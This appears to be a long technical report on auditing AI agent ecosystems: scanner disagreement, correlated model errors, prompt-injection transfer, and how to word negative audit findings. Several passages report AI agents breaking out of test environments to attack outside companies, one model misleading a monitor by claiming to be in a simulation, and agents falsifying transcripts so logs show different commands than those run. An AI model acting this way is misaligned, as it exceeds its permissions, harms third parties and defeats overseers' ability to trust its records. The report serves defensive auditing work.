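A language model can judge meaning, which a phrase search cannot, and it can also sort alerts from other scanners. Li and colleagues tried this sorting on their 848 code alerts. When the model read only the lines around the suspicious operation, it recognised 90.5% of the real flaws, and 60% of the alerts it accepted were real. When it read the whole function, those figures were 63.5% and 66.5%, so it would have dismissed about 115 of the 315 confirmed flaws instead of about 30. Li and colleagues reviewed all 3,428 alerts from their main detectors by hand, and the labelling took about two person-months.

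### Running components in a sandbox

Another way to test a component is to run it with fake passwords or specially marked data and watch where they go. This can detect a flaw whatever language the component uses and however well its author has hidden the harmful part. But it works only if the component starts and the harmful part runs during the test.

Getting a component to start is often harder than testing it. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, tried to run tool servers from 100 popular repositories. They could set up 91 for testing but ran only 35 successfully, mostly because the others failed to build or start. They then tested those 35 in more depth. Of these, 33 ran again, and in 12 of the 33 the marked data appeared in text that an agent would read.

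Not all of these 12 servers are vulnerable. One merely repeated a made-up search term in an error message. The other 21 may still be vulnerable, because the test avoided tools whose names or descriptions suggested that they delete, write or install things, and in 14 servers it never exercised network abilities mentioned in the tools' descriptions. Reporting the result as "12 of 100" would group servers that passed this limited test with servers that never ran.

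Testing servers that are already running avoids having to build them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 640 tool servers on the internet and fully tested 414 of them, which led to 68 registered vulnerabilities. This approach reaches only servers open to the internet, so it misses the many that run privately on a user's own machine. A firm can test its own private servers the same way if it has a safe copy of them.

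Malicious components are harder to catch because attackers may expect a test. Liu and colleagues began with 98,380 skills and used pattern matching and a language model to narrow them to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate several times in an isolated container with fake credentials and a limit of 60 seconds. 762 candidates did something suspicious, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious.

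The test could have missed a very large number of malicious skills, so the 157 confirmed are best treated as a minimum. Liu and colleagues read 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and classed 93.2% as dormant malware, which might run only on a particular date or type of machine. They classed another 1.9% as attacks that need more than one session. If the sample is representative, about 3,900 malicious skills went unconfirmed, 25 times the number confirmed. That estimate is uncertain, because a program can have a harmless reason to check the date or the machine. Liu and colleagues also say that most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously, but were not confirmed as malicious in manual review, were benign.

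This uncertainty also affects their comparison with purely static scanning. They calculate that at most 1.1% of the skills flagged by the best such scanner they tested were malicious. The scanner raised many plain false alarms, such as flagging sample commands in documentation and fake passwords in test files. But the calculation counts only the 157 confirmed skills as malicious, so the true share could be much higher if many of the dormant skills are malicious too.

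### When three scanners disagree

Since each method has gaps, an auditor might run several scanners and trust the results they agree on. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub. The first, VirusTotal, combines about 70 antivirus engines with checks on the reputation of web addresses. The second searches code and text for risky patterns. The third, SkillSpector, uses both fixed rules and a language model to judge a skill's instructions and permissions.

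| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share of all skills | Flagged by no other scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% | 1,821 |
| Static analysis | 4,434 | 6.6% | 805 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% | 26,527 |

The three scanners together flagged 35,600 skills, but only 468 were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged. The highest overlap was 10.4%, between static analysis and SkillSpector.

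That figure overstates the disagreement between SkillSpector and static analysis. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis did, but it flagged over seven times as many overall, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5%. The disagreement between VirusTotal and static analysis is more striking. They flagged similar numbers of skills, so their overlap could have been as high as 85%, but it was 6.5%. In total, 586 skills were flagged by both, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

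VirusTotal and static analysis look for different things, so if only one of them flags a skill, the lack of a flag from the other is little evidence that the alert is wrong. For the same reason, their overlap is a poor basis for estimating how many bad skills both missed.

The registry's final verdicts show a similar split. It judged 206 skills malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Fifty of the 206 had not been flagged by any scanner, and for those the registry relied on other evidence, such as where the skill came from. Among the 25,504 skills it judged suspicious but not malicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. Many of these skills may be harmless. One, which controls a television, came from a known, trusted developer but could also take commands through channels its author had not clearly disclosed.

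These verdicts don't show which scanner was right, because a language model made them after reading the scanners' results, and the published data contain no human judgements to check them against. Koc and colleagues also work for the foundation behind ClawHub and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, although their results are not very favourable to either.

An auditor who investigates every alert would examine more than half the registry, while one who investigates only what all three scanners flag would examine 0.7% of it. Choosing the scanner that suits the root cause is more practical. After an incident with a password-stealing program, the auditor would start with VirusTotal's alerts. If the problem was a skill with more authority than it needed, SkillSpector is more likely to find others like it.

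### Can an agent trigger the flaw?

Li and colleagues tested whether an attacker could reach two kinds of flaws, mistakes in a skill's own code and known vulnerabilities in the packages it depends on. They ran 36 cases in a sandbox, giving each skill the kind of input an attacker might supply through an agent. The attack succeeded in 21 of the 22 cases involving a skill's own code and in none of the 14 involving dependencies.

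The difference comes mainly from where the flaws are. A skill's own scripts receive text directly from the agent, but a flaw in a package usually affects one function among many, and the skill may never call that function. Three of the 14 failed cases involved an image library with a flaw in a function for evaluating formulas, and none of the three skills called that function.

Fourteen cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but a review of the whole registry gave a similar result. The researchers found that 1,555 skills, about half of those whose package versions they could determine, depended on a version with a known vulnerability. Agent input could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555, or 3%. Some of the 47 are minor, including fifteen that could leak a password only if the user's machine had a particular credentials file.

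Li and colleagues then used a live agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to test 200 skills that their code analysis had flagged. They hid instructions in content that the agent had to process. The agent ran the attacker's command with 97 of the skills, but that count probably overstates how many were exploitable. With 95 of the 97, the agent had put the attacker's text into its own command line, and the command ran before the skill started. Manual review had found no real flaw in 56 of the 97 skills.

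To separate the two problems, the researchers repeated the 97 attacks with the original command-line tool and then with one that passes text to a skill without interpreting it as a command. The attack worked with 92 skills in the first test and 10 in the second, so changing that one tool would have prevented most of the attacks without repairing any skills. An auditor who had described the root cause as "skills that handle input unsafely" would have spent months reviewing skills, when most of the danger came from how the agent ran them.

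### Why a count of known vulnerabilities can mislead

Many audits list and count the known vulnerabilities in a system's packages. On ClawHub, such an audit would have listed the 1,555 skills with vulnerable dependencies, but only 81 of these had either a dependency flaw that agent input could reach or a confirmed flaw in their own code. It would also have missed 279 of the 315 skills with confirmed flaws in their own code, because their packages had no known vulnerabilities.

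The count would therefore be a poor guide to what to fix first. Li and colleagues recommend ranking flaws in a skill's own code above alerts about its packages, and dropping packages that the skill never loads. This is good advice for an auditor with limited time, but it is based on one registry and mostly on tests with one fairly weak model.

It also applies less well to components that accept requests from many users. On ClawHub, the largest named group of dependency flaws could only crash or overload a server, and skills don't normally act as servers, although tool servers and package proxies do. OpenAI's agents could exploit flaws in Artifactory because they could send it requests directly. An auditor should therefore assess reachability separately for each kind of component.

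Code in malicious packages, such as the LiteLLM releases of March 2026, can run even if the user never calls a vulnerable function, so Li and colleagues left reports of malicious releases out of their reachability review. An auditor who finds such a release should not wait for a reachability test before responding.

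## Does using different suppliers or models remove the shared path?

The expenses office could run its three agents on models from three developers and buy each tool server from a different firm. If the new models and servers fail for unrelated reasons, a doctored receipt that fools the checking agent will probably not fool the payment agent.

Engineers have long built safety systems on this reasoning. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and a vote among the programs decides the result. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention two early systems that each used a pair of programs. One controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the other controlled railway signals around Gothenburg, turning them red whenever its two programs disagreed.

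Using different suppliers or models makes joint failure much less likely if their failures are independent. Two safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01 would then both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 cases.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model to allow for common causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable all the safeguards at once, and that the rest are independent. For two safeguards that each fail with probability *p*:

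P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If one tenth of failures have a common cause and *p* = 0.01, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. They fail together about 11 times as often as independent safeguards would, and the common cause accounts for nearly all of these joint failures.

A third safeguard of the same kind would only reduce the probability from 0.00108 to 0.00100, while halving β would reduce it to 0.00059. So the office would gain more from finding out what its two safeguards have in common than from buying a third.

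β is difficult to estimate. Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, engineers score a system's design and operation against a checklist and convert the score into a value for β. The model is also crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every safeguard, when in practice it might disable two out of three. Risk analysts for US nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models.

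The difference matters more when an attacker is persistent. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of getting past both safeguards at least once is about 10% at a joint failure rate of 0.0001, but 66% at 0.00108.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, and had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

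Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently.

Using programmers from different universities did not prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice. They did so 325 times, which is over a third of the Californian program's failures.

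About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, a method that gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The specification did not cause either mistake. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be hard for everyone, or that testing might remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If testing does this, the flaws that remain in well-tested products from different suppliers are especially likely to be similar.

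The experiment covered one problem, and its programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Knight and Leveson concluded that users of N-version programming should not calculate reliability as if failures were independent, but they did not conclude that the method never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it.

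It is also hard to test whether the safeguards in a particular system fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when a system must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to count. Even the office would need tens of thousands of realistic fraudulent claims to confirm that its safeguards fail together only once in 10,000.

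### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

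Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer will attract many models and people. In the first dataset, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised the agreement between two models by only about two percentage points after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. A firm that buys the best model from each of three developers may therefore get three models with unusually similar weaknesses.

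Models from different companies can also be more closely connected than they appear. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

A vote among models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models can also lower the vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

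These studies mostly measure whether two models give the same wrong answer once both are wrong. An auditor also needs to know how often they are wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this for models that judged which of two answers was better. Independent errors would give a correlation of 0, and errors on exactly the same cases would give 1. The average correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different developers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, so changing the developer made practically no difference.

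A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into a number of independent votes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.42 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a real panel of nine.

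Some combinations of models do better than others. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models shared fewer errors with open-weight models (whose developers publish the model files) than models within either group shared with one another. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier work in which a jury of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge on several benchmarks.

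### Attacks that work on several developers' models

Attackers choose inputs to fool a model, which exam questions are not designed to do. Tests of how often an attack built for one model also works on another therefore give more direct evidence. Most of these tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

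The researchers then repeated 2,679 of the successful attacks on 15 models, including the 13 from the competition. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

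*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar pattern with agents that use websites. Attacks that succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 also succeeded against other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model.

For the office, this means a weaker model adds little protection behind a strong one. Suppose a payment needs approval from both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the two failed independently at the rates from the competition, about 0.04% of attempts would get past both. But if attacks that beat Claude also beat Gemini 44% to 81% of the time, 0.2% to 0.4% would get past both, which is five to ten times as many. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments and the higher transfer rates are based on 44 attacks.

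The competition may also overstate how easily attacks spread. Participants could adapt a method that had worked on one model to another, and they saw more of each agent's conversation than a real attacker normally would. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. All of them date from 2025, and robustness can change quickly between versions. For example, 16% of the repeated attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against its predecessor.

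Attacks sometimes transfer poorly between models. *CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on defending against prompt injection, reused attacks tuned against other models. They succeeded 7% of the time, or 25.4% after the researchers removed the prompt's warnings against embedded instructions. In that test, these short warnings had a larger effect than many firms could expect from changing supplier.

Still, a few attack methods work very widely. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that together covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The researchers suspect the cause is a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. An auditor who learns that an injection has fooled one agent should test it on every agent that reads outside content, whoever made its model.

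### When the reviewer shares the weakness

An AI model that reviews another model's transcripts may misjudge a case for the same reason that model did. The transcript can also expose the reviewer to an attack, because it still contains any hidden instructions the agent read. An injection that makes an agent send a payment won't necessarily make a reviewer overlook the payment, because the two have different tasks, but an attacker can write text aimed at both.

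Kim and colleagues tested models as judges, using each one's answers to mark those of other models. When a judge and another model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong. In an audit, accepting wrong answers would lead to missed cases, and rejecting right ones would lead to false alarms.

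A different type of reviewer may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how ordinary language models and two "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, scored work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when given instructions meant to prevent them. The study did not establish the cause, and some apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the people whose scores served as the standard.

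The monitor misled by Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed that incident, but Anthropic found that its new live blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Monitors from one developer can therefore fail differently if they do different jobs. Judges that do the same job can fail in the same way even when they come from different developers.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of real cases. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, both miss 4.8%, so the second reviewer catches only about half of what the first one missed. The true correlation for transcripts could be higher or lower. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* advises measuring shared errors on the kind of material the judges will see, and warns against assuming that judges are independent because their models or developers have different names. An auditor could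 measure shared errors on transcripts of known and staged incidents.

An auditor, unlike a voting panel, can also investigate a case if even one reviewer flags it, and settle it by checking logs or asking the owner of the affected machine. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. Investigating every flag causes more false alarms, as with the three scanners on ClawHub.

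### What diversity helps against, and what it costs

Using different suppliers works best when the trouble starts with one supplier and the alternatives don't depend on it.

| Cause | Do different suppliers help? |
|---|---|
| Someone tampers with one supplier's release | Yes, unless the others install the same package |
| An intruder steals a supplier's credential | Yes, if that credential gives no access to the others |
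| One product contains a coding error | Usually, although other products may repeat common errors |
| An attacker hides instructions in a document | Partly, depending on the models and the attack |
| The customer makes a false assumption about its own system | No |
| All the suppliers rely on the same outside company | Not against that company's mistakes |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta developed their models separately, for example, but all four had relied on Irregular's test environments.

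An auditor can check for hidden dependence by tracing each alternative back through the graph. In the worked example of the firm with five agents, malicious gateway G can upload packages to proxy P. If the firm moves agent A to another company's gateway, H, then G no longer handles A's requests. But if H also installs packages from P, an intruder in G can still reach A through P and H, a path two steps longer than the original.

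How the firm arranges the alternatives also matters. An attacker has to fool both models if both must approve each payment, but only one if each model handles half of the payments alone. If each model fails independently with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one fails rises to almost 0.02. Splitting the payments therefore makes it less likely that all of them are at risk, but more likely that some are. This makes sense when the firm could survive a partial loss but not a total one.

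Cost used to be the main objection to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, notes that N independent programs cost around N times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun to experiment with the method again. But if the same model, or several models with similar weaknesses, writes all the versions, they may lose the independence that was the reason for having several.

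Using several suppliers also adds work. For each one, the firm has to manage another set of credentials, software records and security notices, and install the updates. It may also have to accept a less accurate model, because the model whose errors differ most from those of the others is unlikely to be the best. The firm must also decide what happens when two models disagree. The Gothenburg railway could turn its signals red, and the office can hold a payment for a day, but a service that must answer at once has no equally safe response.

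Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than leaving diversity to chance. In the office, that could mean having the payment tool server check the manager's digital signature itself, so that fooling the models is not enough. This check has its own common causes of failure, such as theft of the signing key, so the firm has to keep the key where none of the agents can reach it.

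## What does it show when an audit finds no further cases?

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and reported in September 2026 that it had found no further incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. A few days earlier, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own tests gave no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Both results are reassuring, but neither proves that no further cases exist, because an audit can find nothing for several reasons.

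| Why the audit found nothing | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No further cases exist | An intruder entered one machine and went no further | Rule out the explanations below |
| The cases lay outside what the auditor examined (coverage) | Anthropic's July search left out the January run | Compare the list of runs with a separate record, such as network logs |
| The auditor examined a case but did not recognise it (sensitivity) | A monitor believed Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation | Plant known cases and count how many the audit finds |
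| The logs do not record the event | An agent at OpenAI made its transcript show a different command from the one that ran | Compare the logs with records that the agent could not alter |

Vets have the same problem when they want to declare a herd or a country free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that, to be certain, they would have to test every animal and use a test that never makes a mistake. They can do neither, so they calculate how much infection their tests could have missed. An auditor of AI agents can sometimes examine every run, but to be certain would still need a method that recognises every case.

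### How many runs does an auditor need to read?

In July, Anthropic found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If a fraction *p* of runs contain an intrusion, the probability that a random sample of *n* runs contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Anthropic's rate, a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 4% chance of including an intrusion, and an auditor would need to read about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance.

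The table compares this with the rate Irregular gives for its advanced simulations and with AISI's tests, where 10 of 122 runs included unauthorised actions.

| Where | Share of runs with a case | Chance that 1,000 random runs include one | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July search | 1 in 23,500 | 4% | About 70,000 |
| Irregular's advanced simulations | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Under 10% | At least 30,000 |
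| AISI's tests | 1 in 12 | Almost 100% | About 35 |

These figures assume the auditor samples from a much larger collection of runs with the same rate. An auditor sampling from Anthropic's 141,006 runs themselves would need to read about 55,000, because each run read leaves fewer unread.

Random sampling is therefore a slow way to find rare intrusions. Searching every run for outside addresses, as Anthropic did later, is faster. But a random sample lets the auditor draw conclusions about the runs nobody read, including about intrusions that leave no outside address.

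### The rule of three

If none of *n* patients has had a particular complication, surgeons can be 95% confident that its risk is at most about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule for *n* above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and credit it to the statistician James Hanley.

The rule comes from the formula above. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing is the one at which this would happen 5% of the time:

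(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Suppose an auditor had read 3,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, chosen at random, and found no intrusions. The upper limit on the intrusion rate would be one in 1,000, which would allow for up to 141 intrusions in the whole collection, whereas Anthropic found six.

The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every case. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives a more general formula for disease surveys, which allows for both missed infections and false alarms. If the auditor investigates every alert and rules out the false alarms, only missed cases matter. If the auditor recognises a case with probability *s* (the sensitivity), the chance that a run contains a case and the auditor recognises it is *ps*, so the limit becomes 3/(*ns*). An auditor who recognises half of all intrusions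 and finds none in 3,000 runs can claim only that the rate is below one in 500.

*Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* explains that if every test is negative, investigators can conclude with a stated confidence that an infection is rarer than a chosen threshold. But one positive test doesn't show that the infection is more common than the threshold. After a security incident, though, a single intrusion matters whatever the rate.

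The rule of three works only if the auditor chooses runs at random and the outcome of one run doesn't affect another. OpenAI's agents strongly affected one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face before one of them showed that it could read files on the company's servers. Participation then rose quickly to over 90%. An auditor who had calculated a limit from the previous day's runs would have badly underestimated the danger.

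Anthropic's six runs were not independent either, since four of them were attacks on the same company in the same exercise. An auditor who reads 1,000 runs of one exercise learns little about other exercises.

The rule can fail against a targeted attacker even if the sample is random. Someone who wants the payment agent's bank token may attack only once and disguise the attack as an ordinary reimbursement. If the auditor has a 1% chance of recognising the disguise, finding nothing in 3,000 runs gives an upper limit on the attack rate of one in ten runs, which is too high to be useful. The attacker can also change methods after the audit, so a low rate in past runs is a poor guide to future ones. Even a low limit on the attack rate offers little reassurance, because a single attack can empty the account.

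*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimistic estimates add up when people combine several results. Suppose a firm checks 3,000 runs from each of ten suppliers and finds nothing. The limit for each supplier is 0.1%. If the firm adds the ten limits, the chance that a set of ten runs, one from each supplier, contains a case could be as high as 1%. If it treats all 30,000 checks as one result, the limit for such a set is 0.1%, so adding the limits would overstate the combined risk tenfold.

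The auditor may also have good reasons, before the audit, to think a case likely or unlikely. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for including such knowledge in the calculation, and warn that deliberately cautious limits can lead to worse decisions when people later rely on them.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that one further case exists. The audit covers 80% of runs and recognises half of the cases in them, so it has a 40% chance of finding this one. If it finds nothing, the chance that the case exists falls only to:

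(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 37.5%

If an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a further case, and an audit with a 90% chance of detecting it finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%. If the auditor starts out 90% sure and uses a weaker audit, with about a 40% chance of detecting the case, finding nothing only lowers the chance to 84%.

*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* applies this kind of reasoning to wild polio in Nigeria. The researchers chose a strict threshold for calling a region free of infection because declaring success too early could do serious harm. A firm deciding whether to reconnect its agents after an incident has a similar reason to be strict.

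### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

To measure sensitivity, someone outside the audit team can add known cases to the transcripts and count how many the team finds. These cases can come from past or staged incidents, and they should look like the other transcripts so that reviewers can't pick them out. They also have to go through the whole process, because an earlier filter may discard cases that the final reviewer would catch.

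Anthropic's large search found all four known incidents again, but this result alone can't rule out that the search misses about half of all cases. A search that catches only 47% of cases would still find all four about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that a search catches at least 90% of cases, an auditor would have to plant 29 test cases and find every one. To show that it catches at least 95%, the auditor would have to plant 59 and find them all.

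The planted cases also need to vary. Anthropic tested the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode on its first three incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that attack looked unusually similar to a normal exercise. The 43% average is a poor guide to how the classifier would do on any of the three.

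An auditor should also plant harmless runs to check for false alarms. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests in its public products, flagged all three incidents almost as soon as they processed the instructions, probably because these described a hacking exercise. They would presumably flag most other hacking tests too, and Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests because they flag so much. Flagging all three incidents therefore doesn't show that the classifiers can distinguish an intrusion from a proper run.

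A known case can also show whether a test of a model's behaviour works. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat for rewards did attack, in 38% of its runs, so the simulation can bring out the behaviour. Without that result, the lack of attacks could have been due to a badly designed simulation. The margin of error on the 38% figure is 26% to 52%, which suggests about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three.

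Planted cases are especially useful when AI agents do most of the reading, because people can check only a little of the work. Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand, but they missed some of the agents' errors for some time. They also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Because Sol had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, although they saw no sign of this.

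### Estimating missed cases from two scanners

Planted cases can only resemble attacks that the auditor has thought of. Capture–recapture uses real cases instead. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in the next catch.

Suppose one scanner finds 60 real intrusions, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second scanner has found half of the first scanner's 60 cases. If it finds half of all cases, its own 50 imply a total of 100:

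60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the scanners found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different cases, so they missed about 20. The auditor has to confirm the cases before making this estimate, because false alarms that appear on only one list would raise it.

The method assumes that the scanners miss cases independently. If they tend to miss the same cases, the estimate will be too low. For example, suppose there are another 40 intrusions in which the attackers wrote their instructions in a language that neither scanner supports. The scanners still find 60 and 50 cases with 30 in common, so the formula still gives 100. But the true total is 140, and the scanners have missed 60 cases instead of 20. Two language models may well miss the same cases, even if they come from different developers.

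The estimate can also be too high if the scanners look for different things. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts selected for signs of intrusion, and later 1,196 selected by searching for entries on the message board. The two sets contained about 1,300 different transcripts, so about 180 were in both. The formula would give a total of about 1,900, of which both searches missed about 600. But an agent can use a message board without attacking anyone, so the small overlap is probably due more to the different searches than to missing transcripts.

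Wijk and colleagues checked their coverage in a better way. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the run that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, missing agents could still have written up to about 3% of the board's messages, at 95% confidence (the rule of three). The check also can't detect missing agents that read the board but never posted.

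### Events that the logs do not record

A run's transcript may not record everything the agent did. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some ended too early, partly because sandboxes had restarted and lost recent records. The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI had erased all the messages on an earlier board when it replaced the package proxy on 6 July.

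Agents also falsified some transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read them, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain clear examples. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The researchers also looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out, because more skilful forgery would be harder to detect.

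The agents had to prepare this trick with commands that appeared in their transcripts, so an auditor can search for those commands and treat the rest of the transcript as unreliable. To learn what the agent did after that point, the auditor needs records the agent could not alter, such as network logs or the records of the company it attacked.

### Finding no exploitation and finding no flaw

A system can have a serious flaw for months before anyone exploits it. Irregular's test environments were open to the internet, but models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. An auditor who read 10,000 random runs from Anthropic's July collection would have had about a 65% chance of finding no intrusion, even though Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet in all of them. Trying to open an outside website from inside the environment would have revealed the problem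 much sooner.

Finding no flaw doesn't rule out past exploitation. Irregular's assurance that it had no open issues described its environments when it gave the assurance, not what models had done in them earlier. An organisation therefore has to test its current components and also search its records from earlier periods, when those components may have been different.

### How to word a negative finding

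A phrase such as "no evidence of a breach" would be true even if nobody had looked. METR said its scan was only an initial one and promised more detail, but its short statement omits how many runs it scanned and what the scan could detect. Anthropic gave the number of transcripts and described both stages of its search. It also limited its conclusion to cases "of similar or worse severity", which leaves open whether there were milder ones.

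Vets have a more exact form of words. According to *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, they can state, for example, that they are 95% confident that fewer than a given share of animals have a disease. An auditor can use the same form, together with:

- the scope: which agents, components and kinds of incident the audit covered
- the period in which the runs took place
- the method, including how the auditor chose the runs
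- the measured sensitivity, and the cases used to measure it
- the gaps in the logs

With invented numbers, the expenses office might write:

> Our three agents made 40,000 runs from 1 March to 31 August. We have complete logs for 38,000. We chose 6,000 of these at random, and two reviewers read each one for payments, messages or connections that the task did not allow. They found none. In a blind test, the same reviewers caught 48 of 60 planted cases, or 80%. If real cases are about as easy to recognise as the planted ones, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,600 of the logged runs contain one. We cannot draw any conclusion about the 2,000 runs that lack complete logs. We also cannot tell from the logs whether anyone used the payment agent's bank token from outside our systems.

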